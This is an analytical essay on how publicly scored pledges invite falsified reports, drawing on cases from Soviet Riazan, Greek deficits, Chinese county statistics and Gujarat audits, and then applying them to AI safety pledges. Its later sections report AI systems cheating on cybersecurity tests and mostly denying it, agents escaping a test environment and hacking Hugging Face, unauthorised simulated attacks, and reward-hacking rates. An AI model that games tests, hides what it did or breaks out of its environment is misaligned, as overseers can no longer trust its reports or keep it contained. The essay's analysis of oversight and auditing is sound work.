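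A later experiment by Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, also found that pledge-and-review did not improve cooperation, although it could act as a safeguard. Students playing once for small sums are a poor model of governments that negotiate for decades. But the real task is harder in several ways, since there are far more than five governments and they express their pledges in different units, which makes the pledges difficult to grade fairly.

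### Easy pledges instead of false reports

A government that sets its own target can avoid the need to falsify results by choosing one it expects to meet anyway. If it expects its emissions to fall by 20%, it can pledge a 15% cut and later report truthfully that it met the pledge.

Some Paris pledges promise a reduction relative to "business as usual", the government's forecast of emissions without new policies. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons a year and forecasts 150 million for 2030. It pledges to stay 20% below the forecast, at 120 million. If emissions rise to 115 million, it has met its pledge while emitting 15% more than before. If it had forecast 120 million, the same 20% pledge would have required it to cut emissions to 96 million.

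The incentive is now to exaggerate the forecast rather than the measurement. Experts can check fuel sales and power stations to see whether 115 million is right, but they cannot observe emissions in a future without the new policies. Proving that a forecast is dishonest is therefore as hard here as it was in Greece.

Theory gives another reason to expect weak pledges. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) models negotiations in which each party proposes only its own contribution and all must then accept the whole set. The resulting pledges are inefficient, meaning a different set could make every party better off.

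Players in the experiment pledged more when they knew that others would grade them, which seems to contradict this worry. But grades for pledges and grades for results create different incentives. When players graded each other before contributing, a higher pledge earned a better grade. When they graded each other at the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. A government that learns this over several rounds of Paris pledges may pledge more cautiously. The students had little time to learn it, because they played the real game only once, after three practice rounds.

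Participants in the experiment also could not misreport their contributions, so it cannot show whether ambitious pledges lead to false reports. The Riazan affair shows that they can, since Larionov resorted to fraud to keep a public promise. A leader's public pledge can be harder to abandon than an order from above. Unlike governments that make pledges under the Paris Agreement, however, Larionov had a superior who could end his career if he failed.

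Governments had to submit their first reports under the new Paris rules by the end of 2024, generally with emissions data up to 2022. The pledges they made before the Paris conference end in 2025 or 2030, so these reports came too early to show whether governments had kept them. Emissions figures for 2030 are not due until 2032. Until then, a government that is far behind can say it intends to catch up, which is easier and safer than falsifying its emissions.

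## What independent measurement and audits change

Reforms can reduce falsification in several ways. They can give the scorer an independent measurement, meaning a figure for the same quantity from someone the reporter does not control. They can keep the reporter's figure in use but make a lie more likely to be discovered (a higher *p* in the housing office model). Or they can hand the counting to someone who gains nothing from the result. Most reforms do more than one of these, so it is often unclear which of them worked. The best evidence comes from places where a lottery, or a decision made years earlier for another purpose, determined whom the authorities checked.

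### Survey teams in Chinese counties

In May 2009 China's National Bureau of Statistics and other central bodies began a campaign against local leaders who falsified data. New rules set penalties, from a warning to dismissal, for leaders who altered figures, told others to alter them or retaliated against people who exposed the falsification. The rules also covered leaders who failed to notice severe distortions in their own data, so a county's leader could no longer put all the blame on a statistician.

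The rules applied everywhere, but Beijing could enforce them better in some counties than in others. Since 2005 the bureau had kept survey teams in about 40% of counties to collect data such as consumer prices, household incomes and grain harvests. Beijing appointed and paid these teams, so county leaders had less power over them than over the ordinary statistical office. From 2009 the teams also looked for falsified data and could report it directly to the bureau. Nian compared counties with and without teams, 1,779 in all, from 2005 to 2018.

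Nobody knows a county's true growth, so Nian used night-time light as a rough guide and estimated an equation of this form:

reported growth = *a* × growth in light + *β* × (1 for a county with a team after 2009, otherwise 0) + county effect + year effect.

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the year effect accounts for events that affected all of them. The coefficient *β* is the extra change in reported growth, beyond what light explains, in counties with teams. With the fullest set of controls, it was −0.58 percentage points, or 5.3% of average reported growth. After nine years, a county with a team would report an economy about 5% smaller than it would have without one.

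Most of the teams grew out of rural survey teams from 1984, and the bureau had chosen the counties for those at random within each province, not for their honesty. Nian found similar results when using only the differences that came from this random draw. Reported growth had also followed the same path in both groups of counties before 2009.

The correction for light is the weaker part of the design. In Nian's estimates, 10% more light went with only about 0.2 percentage points more reported growth, so the correction is small and might have missed a real slowdown of half a point. But it is hard to see why such a slowdown would have begun in 2009 and mainly affected counties that won a draw in 1984.

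The threat of exposure seems to have mattered more than the extra data. The teams' arrival in 2005 had no visible effect on reported growth, which fell only when they gained the task of catching falsifiers. They also did not calculate a rival GDP figure. The reform did not change how often leaders were replaced, and the same leaders reported less growth after it than before, so it worked by deterring falsification rather than by removing leaders.

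How well such a threat deters falsification depends on what happens to leaders who are caught. Suppose inspectors catch one exaggeration in five. If the superior only subtracts the exaggerations that are caught, each false point still adds 0.8 points to a leader's score on average, so lying remains attractive unless it is punished separately. If the superior instead rules out promotion for anyone caught, a leader who adds even one false point risks losing the whole prize. In Nian's model of two competing leaders, they falsify less under the second rule, but under either rule they falsify more when they care more about promotion.

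The data fit that last prediction. The teams had less effect on leaders who had more to gain from promotion and so had the strongest reason to lie. The teams also had less effect where local institutions were poor, possibly because leaders there could interfere with a team or win it over.

A county with no team might exaggerate more once checks made its neighbours cautious, or less if its leader took those checks as a warning. Nian found almost no effect either way. Each neighbour with a team lowered a county's reported growth by 0.01 points. But for an average county, which had two such neighbours, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of nearly as much, so a spillover half the size of the direct effect is possible.

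Officials who can no longer falsify growth figures may try harder to raise actual growth. After the reform, governments in counties with teams gave more emphasis in their annual work reports to attracting business and to market reforms. Bank lending and the number of new firms rose, and residents said they trusted local officials more. Yet the light visible from space hardly changed, so any gain in output was too small for satellites to detect. Corruption did not change either. And a team that catches false GDP figures gives officials no reason to report other figures honestly, such as the revenue that Nanning inflated in 2024.

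### Automatic air monitors

In China, city environmental bureaus used to pass on air pollution readings from their own stations, which gave staff a chance to change them first. From 2012 the central government introduced a network of automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing and published them in real time, so cities no longer reported on the air quality they were responsible for.

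*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares readings from 654 stations just before and just after their cities joined the network, which happened on different dates. Real pollution changes with the weather and the season, but it should not jump on the day a city connects a new system. Reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed higher, while satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump.

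If a reading of 135 units had previously appeared as 100, the old system had concealed about a quarter of the pollution. That is a much larger error than the few false blue-sky days other researchers found in Beijing, but the two figures measure different things, because a city can understate pollution on very dirty days without reporting any of them as blue-sky days.

Falsification may not explain all of the 35% jump. A new instrument may pick up more dust than a worn one, and satellite data can rule out a sudden change in the air but not a change in the equipment. The jump was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Officials in dirty cities had more to hide, which supports the idea that they had altered the readings, but poor cities may also have had worse instruments. Whatever the cause, residents had been misinformed, and online searches for face masks and air filters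 rose after the switch.

The automatic network removed the easiest way to falsify a reading, which was to change the number before it reached Beijing, but people could still alter the air at the inlet. In 2018 a court in Shanxi province convicted 16 people of interfering with the monitors in the city of Linfen. They had blocked the samplers and sprayed water around them, so the instruments correctly measured air that differed from what residents were breathing.

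Monitoring can also distort the activity it measures. In the United States, many air monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was cleaner on the days they ran, so their readings were accurate for those days but understated average pollution.

### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

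In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they divided 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups by lottery. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

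Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They too reported more truthfully at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the trial did not simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Many of these auditors were what Bevan and Hood, writing about English hospitals, called reactive gamers, since their honesty changed with the client.

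The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The improvement was moderate, but it was in actual pollution, not just the reported figures, and very few studies of falsified figures have measured a real change like this.

The lottery makes this trial the strongest evidence that a checker's incentives matter, but it cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus were tested as a package. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get weaker results. The trial also lasted just two years, with researchers watching. A plant that expects the new system to be permanent has more reason to look for ways to bribe an assigned auditor.

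A second trial in Gujarat suggests that more frequent checks are not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) report that doubling the rate at which government inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants raised compliance only slightly. The regulator mostly punished extreme violations, and its inspectors were already visiting the plants they suspected of committing them, so the extra visits found fewer extreme violations.

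Research elsewhere supports this. According to Nian, a study of Italian towns found that independent auditors improved municipal finances, while auditors appointed by the mayor did not. In Brazil, a random audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mostly because officials feared legal action. In Puerto Rico, audits that politicians could anticipate improved their behaviour only temporarily. These studies concern money rather than statistics, but a plant that chooses its own auditor has the same advantage as a mayor who does.

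### Informal ties

Superiors can also learn about local conditions through personal contacts. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, estimated plausible growth rates for Chinese cities using random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules. They treated official growth above these estimates as falsification. The excess was smaller in cities where higher-level leaders had strong informal networks.

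They interpret this to mean that formal and informal information can substitute for each other. A provincial leader who can telephone an old colleague in the city does not depend on the growth figure, and the mayor knows that the leader may hear a different account. This informal check does not require an inspector's visit and may never produce a second figure on paper.

Another explanation is that officials with friends at a higher level may win promotion through them and so have less need of a good figure. This would also fit the weaker bunching among provincial governors with connections. Connections are not randomly assigned. The estimate of plausible growth is also uncertain, so some of what counts as falsification may be real growth that the method failed to predict.

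In Riazan, the trust between Larionov and his district secretaries had the opposite effect, because it made the meat fraud possible. The effect of trust probably depends on what the superior wants to hear. A leader who wants the truth can learn it from a friend in the district, but one who has promised Moscow 150,000 tons can enlist that friend in the fraud. The same difficulty limited the Soviet control agencies, whose investigators often learned the truth and then did little with it.

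### Eurostat's new powers

A regulation of July 2010 gave Eurostat the audit powers it had lacked when Greece misreported its deficits. When Eurostat sees significant risks or problems with a country's data, it can now make "methodological visits" and examine the accounts of public bodies at every level, from ministries to local authorities and social security funds. If Eurostat had had these powers in April 2009, it could have asked to see Greek hospitals' unpaid bills instead of accepting a certificate from the health ministry.

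A second regulation, in 2011, introduced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for euro-area governments that misreport deficits or debts, intentionally or through serious negligence. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, has fined two countries on the Commission's proposal, each because of figures from one of its regions.

| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the fine | 2015 | 2018 |
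| Region | Valencia | Salzburg |
| What the figures left out | Health spending | Debt |
| Amount left out, € million | 1,893 | 1,192 |
| Fine, € million | 18.93 | 26.82 |
| Fine as a share of the amount | 1% | 2.25% |

To set a fine, the Council starts at 5% of the misstated amount and adjusts for the circumstances. It found serious negligence rather than intent in both cases. Spain challenged its fine, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017.

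Fines of this size cannot deter much by themselves. At the time, Valencia would have paid more than 1% interest on a one-year loan of the same amount. The national government is also liable for a figure it may not have known was false, as a health minister can be for the vaccination reports of distant clinics. This gives a finance ministry a reason to check its regions, but the regional officials who left the bills out may lose nothing. Governments probably worry more about the embarrassment and the inspections that come with it than about the money.

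The Valencian case also shows that an audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. The region's audit office had described the unrecorded health spending in its yearly reports long before Eurostat received corrected figures, but the people who compiled the national deficit did not use its findings.

Nobody has tested the effect of Eurostat's powers with a design as good as Nian's or the Gujarat trial's. The powers apply to every member state, so there is no group of similar countries without them for comparison. Euro2day's *Eurostat* reports that the agency accepted Greece's fiscal figures without reservation from November 2010 onwards. The lack of a reservation had meant little in April 2009, but it means more when the agency can inspect the accounts.

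### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, who had spent his career at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became head of ELSTAT, the newly independent Greek statistical office, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat the corrected deficits and debts for 2006 to 2009 that became the accepted figures, including a 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP. He did not first ask ELSTAT's board to vote on them.

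Greek authorities opened an investigation in 2011 and charged him in 2013. Several cases followed, and courts sometimes reached opposite conclusions in the same case.

| Case | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity against the state | Inflating the 2009 deficit | Judges cleared him three times, most recently in 2019 |
| Violation of duty | Mainly, sending the figures without a vote of the board | Acquittal in 2016, conviction in 2017, annulment in 2026 |
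| Slander | A complaint by an official responsible for the earlier figures | The Supreme Court annulled a ruling against him in May 2023 |

The first accusation was the more serious. Its supporters believed that Georgiou had exaggerated the deficit to push Greece into an international bailout and the austerity that came with it. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) reports that prosecutors at the Supreme Court revived the charge by having two earlier acquittals annulled.

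The violation-of-duty case against Georgiou did not depend on whether the figures were right. He was accused of failing to put them to a vote. Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT Chief Georgiou Acquitted for Criminal Breach of Duty* (2016) lists two further complaints, that he had kept his IMF post for a few months after taking over at ELSTAT and that he had not convened the board. The court of first instance rejected all the claims after a five-hour hearing. A prosecutor had the acquittal set aside, and in 2017 an appeals court convicted him on the voting charge and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. The Supreme Court confirmed the conviction in June 2018.

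The conviction conflicted with the European Statistics Code of Practice, which makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for deciding methods and the content and timing of publications. A board that can question its president has some value, since one person with sole control over a deficit figure could also falsify it. But a board can question a method without voting on the result. If its members can vote to lower the reported deficit, anyone who wants a lower figure needs only to influence a majority of them.

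Georgiou took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial. He had asked the Greek Supreme Court to let the EU's Court of Justice interpret the Code, but it did not do so and did not explain why. The ruling did not annul the conviction. Greece challenged the ruling but withdrew the challenge in July 2023. By the end of the year, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* (2023), Georgiou had asked the Greek courts to reopen the case.

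The Supreme Court had agreed to do so by August 2025, when the International Statistical Institute welcomed the decision in a statement (ISI, 2025). At the hearing on 19 September, a deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction. Xafa (2025) reports in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the prosecutor believed the appeals court had misinterpreted the Code.

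Almost a year later, in about August 2026, the judges annulled the conviction with decision 922/2026. The press reported this in September, including in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) and bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). According to the *Ta Nea* column *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the 2017 judgment had "wrongly interpreted and applied" the law, and that Georgiou had acted as the Code required.

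Commentators disagree about who was behind the prosecutions. The *Ta Nea* column blames the Greek right, and argues that clearing Georgiou would also have vindicated the centre-left government that asked for the bailout. Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board, thinks that the conservative New Democracy and the radical-left Syriza both found it useful to say a statistician had invented the deficit, because that blamed austerity on foreign lenders and a corrupt official rather than on the parties that had run up the debt. Both writers have a side in the argument, but they agree that powerful people opposed the deficit figure long after Eurostat accepted it.

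The law protected the figures but not the person who signed them. Eurostat used the figures, and Xafa writes that ELSTAT still follows the same method, but the signer spent 15 years in court. An independent statistician is supposed to have no stake in the result, but the threat of prosecution creates a large one. From 2018 to 2026, any head of ELSTAT knew that Greece's highest court had upheld a criminal conviction for sending Eurostat accurate figures without a vote. A cautious successor could avoid that risk by letting the board decide. The model of the housing office leaves out the risk of being punished for an honest report, because only lying carries a penalty in it.

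Prosecutors, judges and a former official with a grievance brought this about without ministers having to give ELSTAT an order or cut its budget. A law that separates a statistical office from the finance ministry does not bind any of them. Eurostat's powers did not help either, because they cover a government's accounts and not its criminal courts.

The slander case could outlast the others. The plaintiff had overseen the original 2006 to 2009 figures, which Georgiou's office revised. Amstat News (2023) reported that, after the Supreme Court annulled the ruling, the plaintiff potentially had until 2041 to request a retrial, and that Georgiou intended to request one himself to end the uncertainty.

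## Whether scored AI safety pledges would invite false national reports

Governments have had little reason to falsify reports about AI safety, because nobody appears to grade such reports publicly. That may change in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, and ask members to agree on rules for advanced AI. If somebody then publicly grades or ranks how well each government keeps its promises, those promises become scored pledges.

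Most of the evidence so far comes from companies, which have made more specific promises than governments. This evidence applies to governments only indirectly, since a company can lose customers over a bad grade while a government mainly risks embarrassment. But much of the content of a national report on AI safety would come from the same companies.

### Promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable AI models. Four more joined later. The companies promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

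*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. A civil society group applied a stricter standard and found after the deadline that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but careful readers can disagree about whether the policy fulfils the promise.

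The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, collects reports from companies without grading them. Companies fill in a questionnaire based on the 11 actions in a code of conduct, including how they handle incidents. The OECD received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and launched a revised version of the framework in June 2026. It publishes the answers in full, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is not an endorsement or certification. A company therefore gains little from a false answer, unless customers mistake participation for approval.

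The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies without relying mainly on their own reports. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected public documents and test results on nine companies and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies using 37 indicators. The American company Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts' marks for the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own actions, so a company's score can partly measure its government.

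In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the 31st. They should also have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor reports nothing for years. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat.

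### Promises by governments

The closest thing to a scored AI pledge by governments comes from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) describes how analysts scored each member on what it did over the following year. A member received +1 for promoting both cooperation and discussions on governance, 0 for promoting only cooperation, and −1 for neither.

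All 20 members received +1. The rules let analysts count a verbal affirmation alone, and the action did not have to be new. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and a UN resolution that the General Assembly had adopted by consensus. A government has no reason to lie about a target that everybody reaches, but the score does not show which governments made AI safer.

According to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), the group's analysts rely on public information, documents and the media rather than grading governments' own reports, and can change a score when new material appears.

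Several indexes rank countries on AI more broadly. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) covers AI governance in 40 countries, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) compares countries' institutions, rules and research on safety. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes an index that covers 135 countries with the help of regional experts. These indexes compare national policies and conditions, and none seems to check a government's own safety report against the facts. The international AI summits have not provided such a check either. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* observes that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi set up no way to track voluntary commitments. The non-profit Partnership on AI says in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it plans to track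 them itself.

Britain's proposal for 2027, the Manchester Compact, could lead to national reports. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers, and AI should be a force for good. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards for discussion. The aims do not yet include a target, a report or a score. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that the plan needs the United States and China. Either could ask for weaker terms in return for joining.

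| Arrangement | Who makes the promises | Who supplies the evidence | Who grades the result in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies | Companies | Independent trackers |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies and other organisations | The same organisations | Nobody |
| AI Safety Index | No pledge of its own | Institute staff, with a company survey | A panel of experts |
| White House accord | Six companies | Companies and the auditors they hire | Nobody so far |
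| G20 pledge of 2023 | Governments | Researchers, from public sources | G20 Research Group |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Governments | Undecided | Undecided |

### From the developer to the international scorer

If the Compact required an annual national report on AI incidents and risks, most of the facts would come from inside companies and pass through several people or offices before reaching the report.

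| Who reports | To whom | What a good figure brings |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its auditor and the national authority | Customers, investors and fewer restrictions |
| The auditor | The developer and the national authority | Another contract, if the developer chooses the auditor |
| The national authority | Ministers | Evidence that its oversight works |
| The government | The international scorer | Prestige, and a better reputation for its AI industry |
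| The international scorer | The public | Governments that are willing to keep taking part |

Nobody in this chain loses money when the reported figure is better than the true one, whereas a buyer of Soviet steel lost money when the reported steel did not exist. The people whom an unsafe system might harm are outside the chain and may not know that a report exists.

Small omissions at each stage of reporting can add up. Suppose developers record 100 serious incidents but decide that ten do not meet the official definition. The national authority applies the definition a little more narrowly and removes a tenth of the remaining 90, and the ministry removes a tenth of the remaining 81. The international scorer hears of about 73 incidents. Each office could defend its decisions as reclassification, and the minister who signs the report might believe it is accurate.

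The national authority is in a similar position to a Soviet regional party secretary, because it judges the developers and also answers for their performance. But an authority can be willing to publish bad news. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute ran the tests before the model's public release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). OpenAI is an American company, however, so this does not show how frank the institute would be about a company on which the British government had staked its industrial policy.

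### What an outsider can check

The figures in a national report would differ greatly in how hard they are to falsify.

| Indicator | How an outsider can check it | How to improve it without making AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| The country has a safety institute | Look up its budget, staff and legal powers | Open a small office that has no access to models |
| The number of tests it ran | Compare its test reports with developers' records | Split one test into several, or run easy ones |
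| The number of incidents | Compare the list with press reports and victims' accounts | Define incidents narrowly, or stop looking for them |
| A judgement that risk is low | Repeat the assessment with full access | Choose a lenient assessor or a convenient threshold |

A government that falsely claimed to have an AI safety institute would soon face ridicule, but if it called a risk low when its own experts privately thought it moderate, probably no one would ever prove it. Unfortunately, a sound judgement of the risk is a much better indicator of safety than the existence of an institute.

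An accurate count of completed tests can still mislead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the British institute gave five advanced models cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not acknowledge the cheating when asked. A government could truthfully report 50 completed tests even if the results overstated what the models could do without cheating, or failed to show how they behave outside a test.

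Weak science also makes convenient judgements easier to defend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". If experts cannot agree on how to measure a risk, an official can pick the most favourable method without clearly lying.

### How an incident count punishes honesty

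The number of AI incidents a government reports depends on how many occur, how many somebody notices and how many of those the government discloses:

incidents reported = incidents that occur × share noticed × share disclosed.

Take two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents reported | 16 | 6 |

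A scorer who treats a low count as a sign of safety would rank B well ahead of A, although B had three times as many incidents. If A improves its monitoring and notices 90% of its incidents, it will report 18 and look even worse. B can improve its score by monitoring less, without reporting any false numbers.

China's ceilings on accidental deaths also tempted officials to underreport, but relatives usually know about a death. An AI agent's escape from a test environment may be easier to hide, because the only record may be a log on the developer's own servers.

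Disclosure of AI safety incidents was uneven in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. When the AI Security Institute listed recent incidents of this kind, it cited accounts published by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, but for a case at Meta it cited a news story. A ranking of the four that favored the fewest self-reported incidents on that list would put Meta first, with none.

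Rewarding a high count would be no better, because governments could pad their reports with trivial incidents. A more promising measure is the share of independently discovered incidents that the government had already reported. If journalists and researchers found ten typical incidents in each country, country A would already have reported about eight of them and country B about one, so this measure would correctly rank A first.

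This measure would make most countries look more open than they are, because outsiders mostly find conspicuous incidents, which governments are also most likely to report. It also provides little information about incidents that never leave a company's own computers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's published risk reports are a good test of how far an outsider can check a claim that risk is low. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk as low, up from very low in February.

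METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of harm from misalignment was low, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An international scorer who recorded only "low risk, confirmed by an outside reviewer" would miss this disagreement, which matters because a risk that is low only because models lack capability will rise as they improve.

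METR had similar doubts about the risk that AI could automate research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support a rating of very low. Another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a scorer comparing the two reports would need to know that the target had changed.

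These reviews are evidence of weak arguments rather than falsification. Anthropic made its own misalignment rating worse and admitted to lapses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company that only wanted to look good would have left these out, though admitting to some lapses does not prove there were no others.

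The terms of the reviews show how hard it is to get both access and openness. For the October review of misalignment, METR's staff relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had taken on that review before Anthropic changed its terms. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

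The fuller access led to a less open publication. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

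The assessment still made news, which a self-report might not have. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI systems twice as fast as the year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

### Promises that companies changed

Some companies have weakened their promises instead of falsely reporting that they kept them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

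A company that publicly rewrites a promise has not falsified anything, and critics can see the change. A government that sets its own AI targets could also do this, as governments already can with their climate pledges.

### Gray Swan's tests of the models themselves

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from tests that Gray Swan runs itself. It covers 17 sets of tests, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to appear to complete a task. Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated varied widely.

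| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models cover almost the whole range. A single grade for a company hides such differences, and one for a country would hide more, since all six models in the table come from American developers.

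Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. The tests measure how models behave on set tasks, so they cannot show whether a government concealed an incident or ignored a warning.

### Why governments might falsify

Secrecy would make a false national report on AI safety harder to expose than most false statistics. A government could withhold the evidence behind a risk assessment as a trade secret, as Anthropic did, or on national security grounds. Greece kept its weapons deliveries confidential while assuring Eurostat that it had full information about them.

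The terms "serious incident", "independent check" and "human control" are also loosely defined. They leave more room for argument than "government deficit" does, and finance ministries found plenty to argue about in what counts as a deficit.

Governments may also want to protect their leading AI companies. If a government admitted that such a company's models were dangerous, foreign customers could avoid them or foreign regulators could restrict them. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. If France's score depended partly on Mistral's safety record, French officials would have a reason to describe that record generously.

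A good score could also be worth money. Anthropic has filed to list its shares on the stock market, as Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and investors may care how outsiders rate its safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the company grades as relevant to businesses choosing a supplier, but warned that they did not certify how safely any model performs. Countries could similarly use good scores to compete for AI investment.

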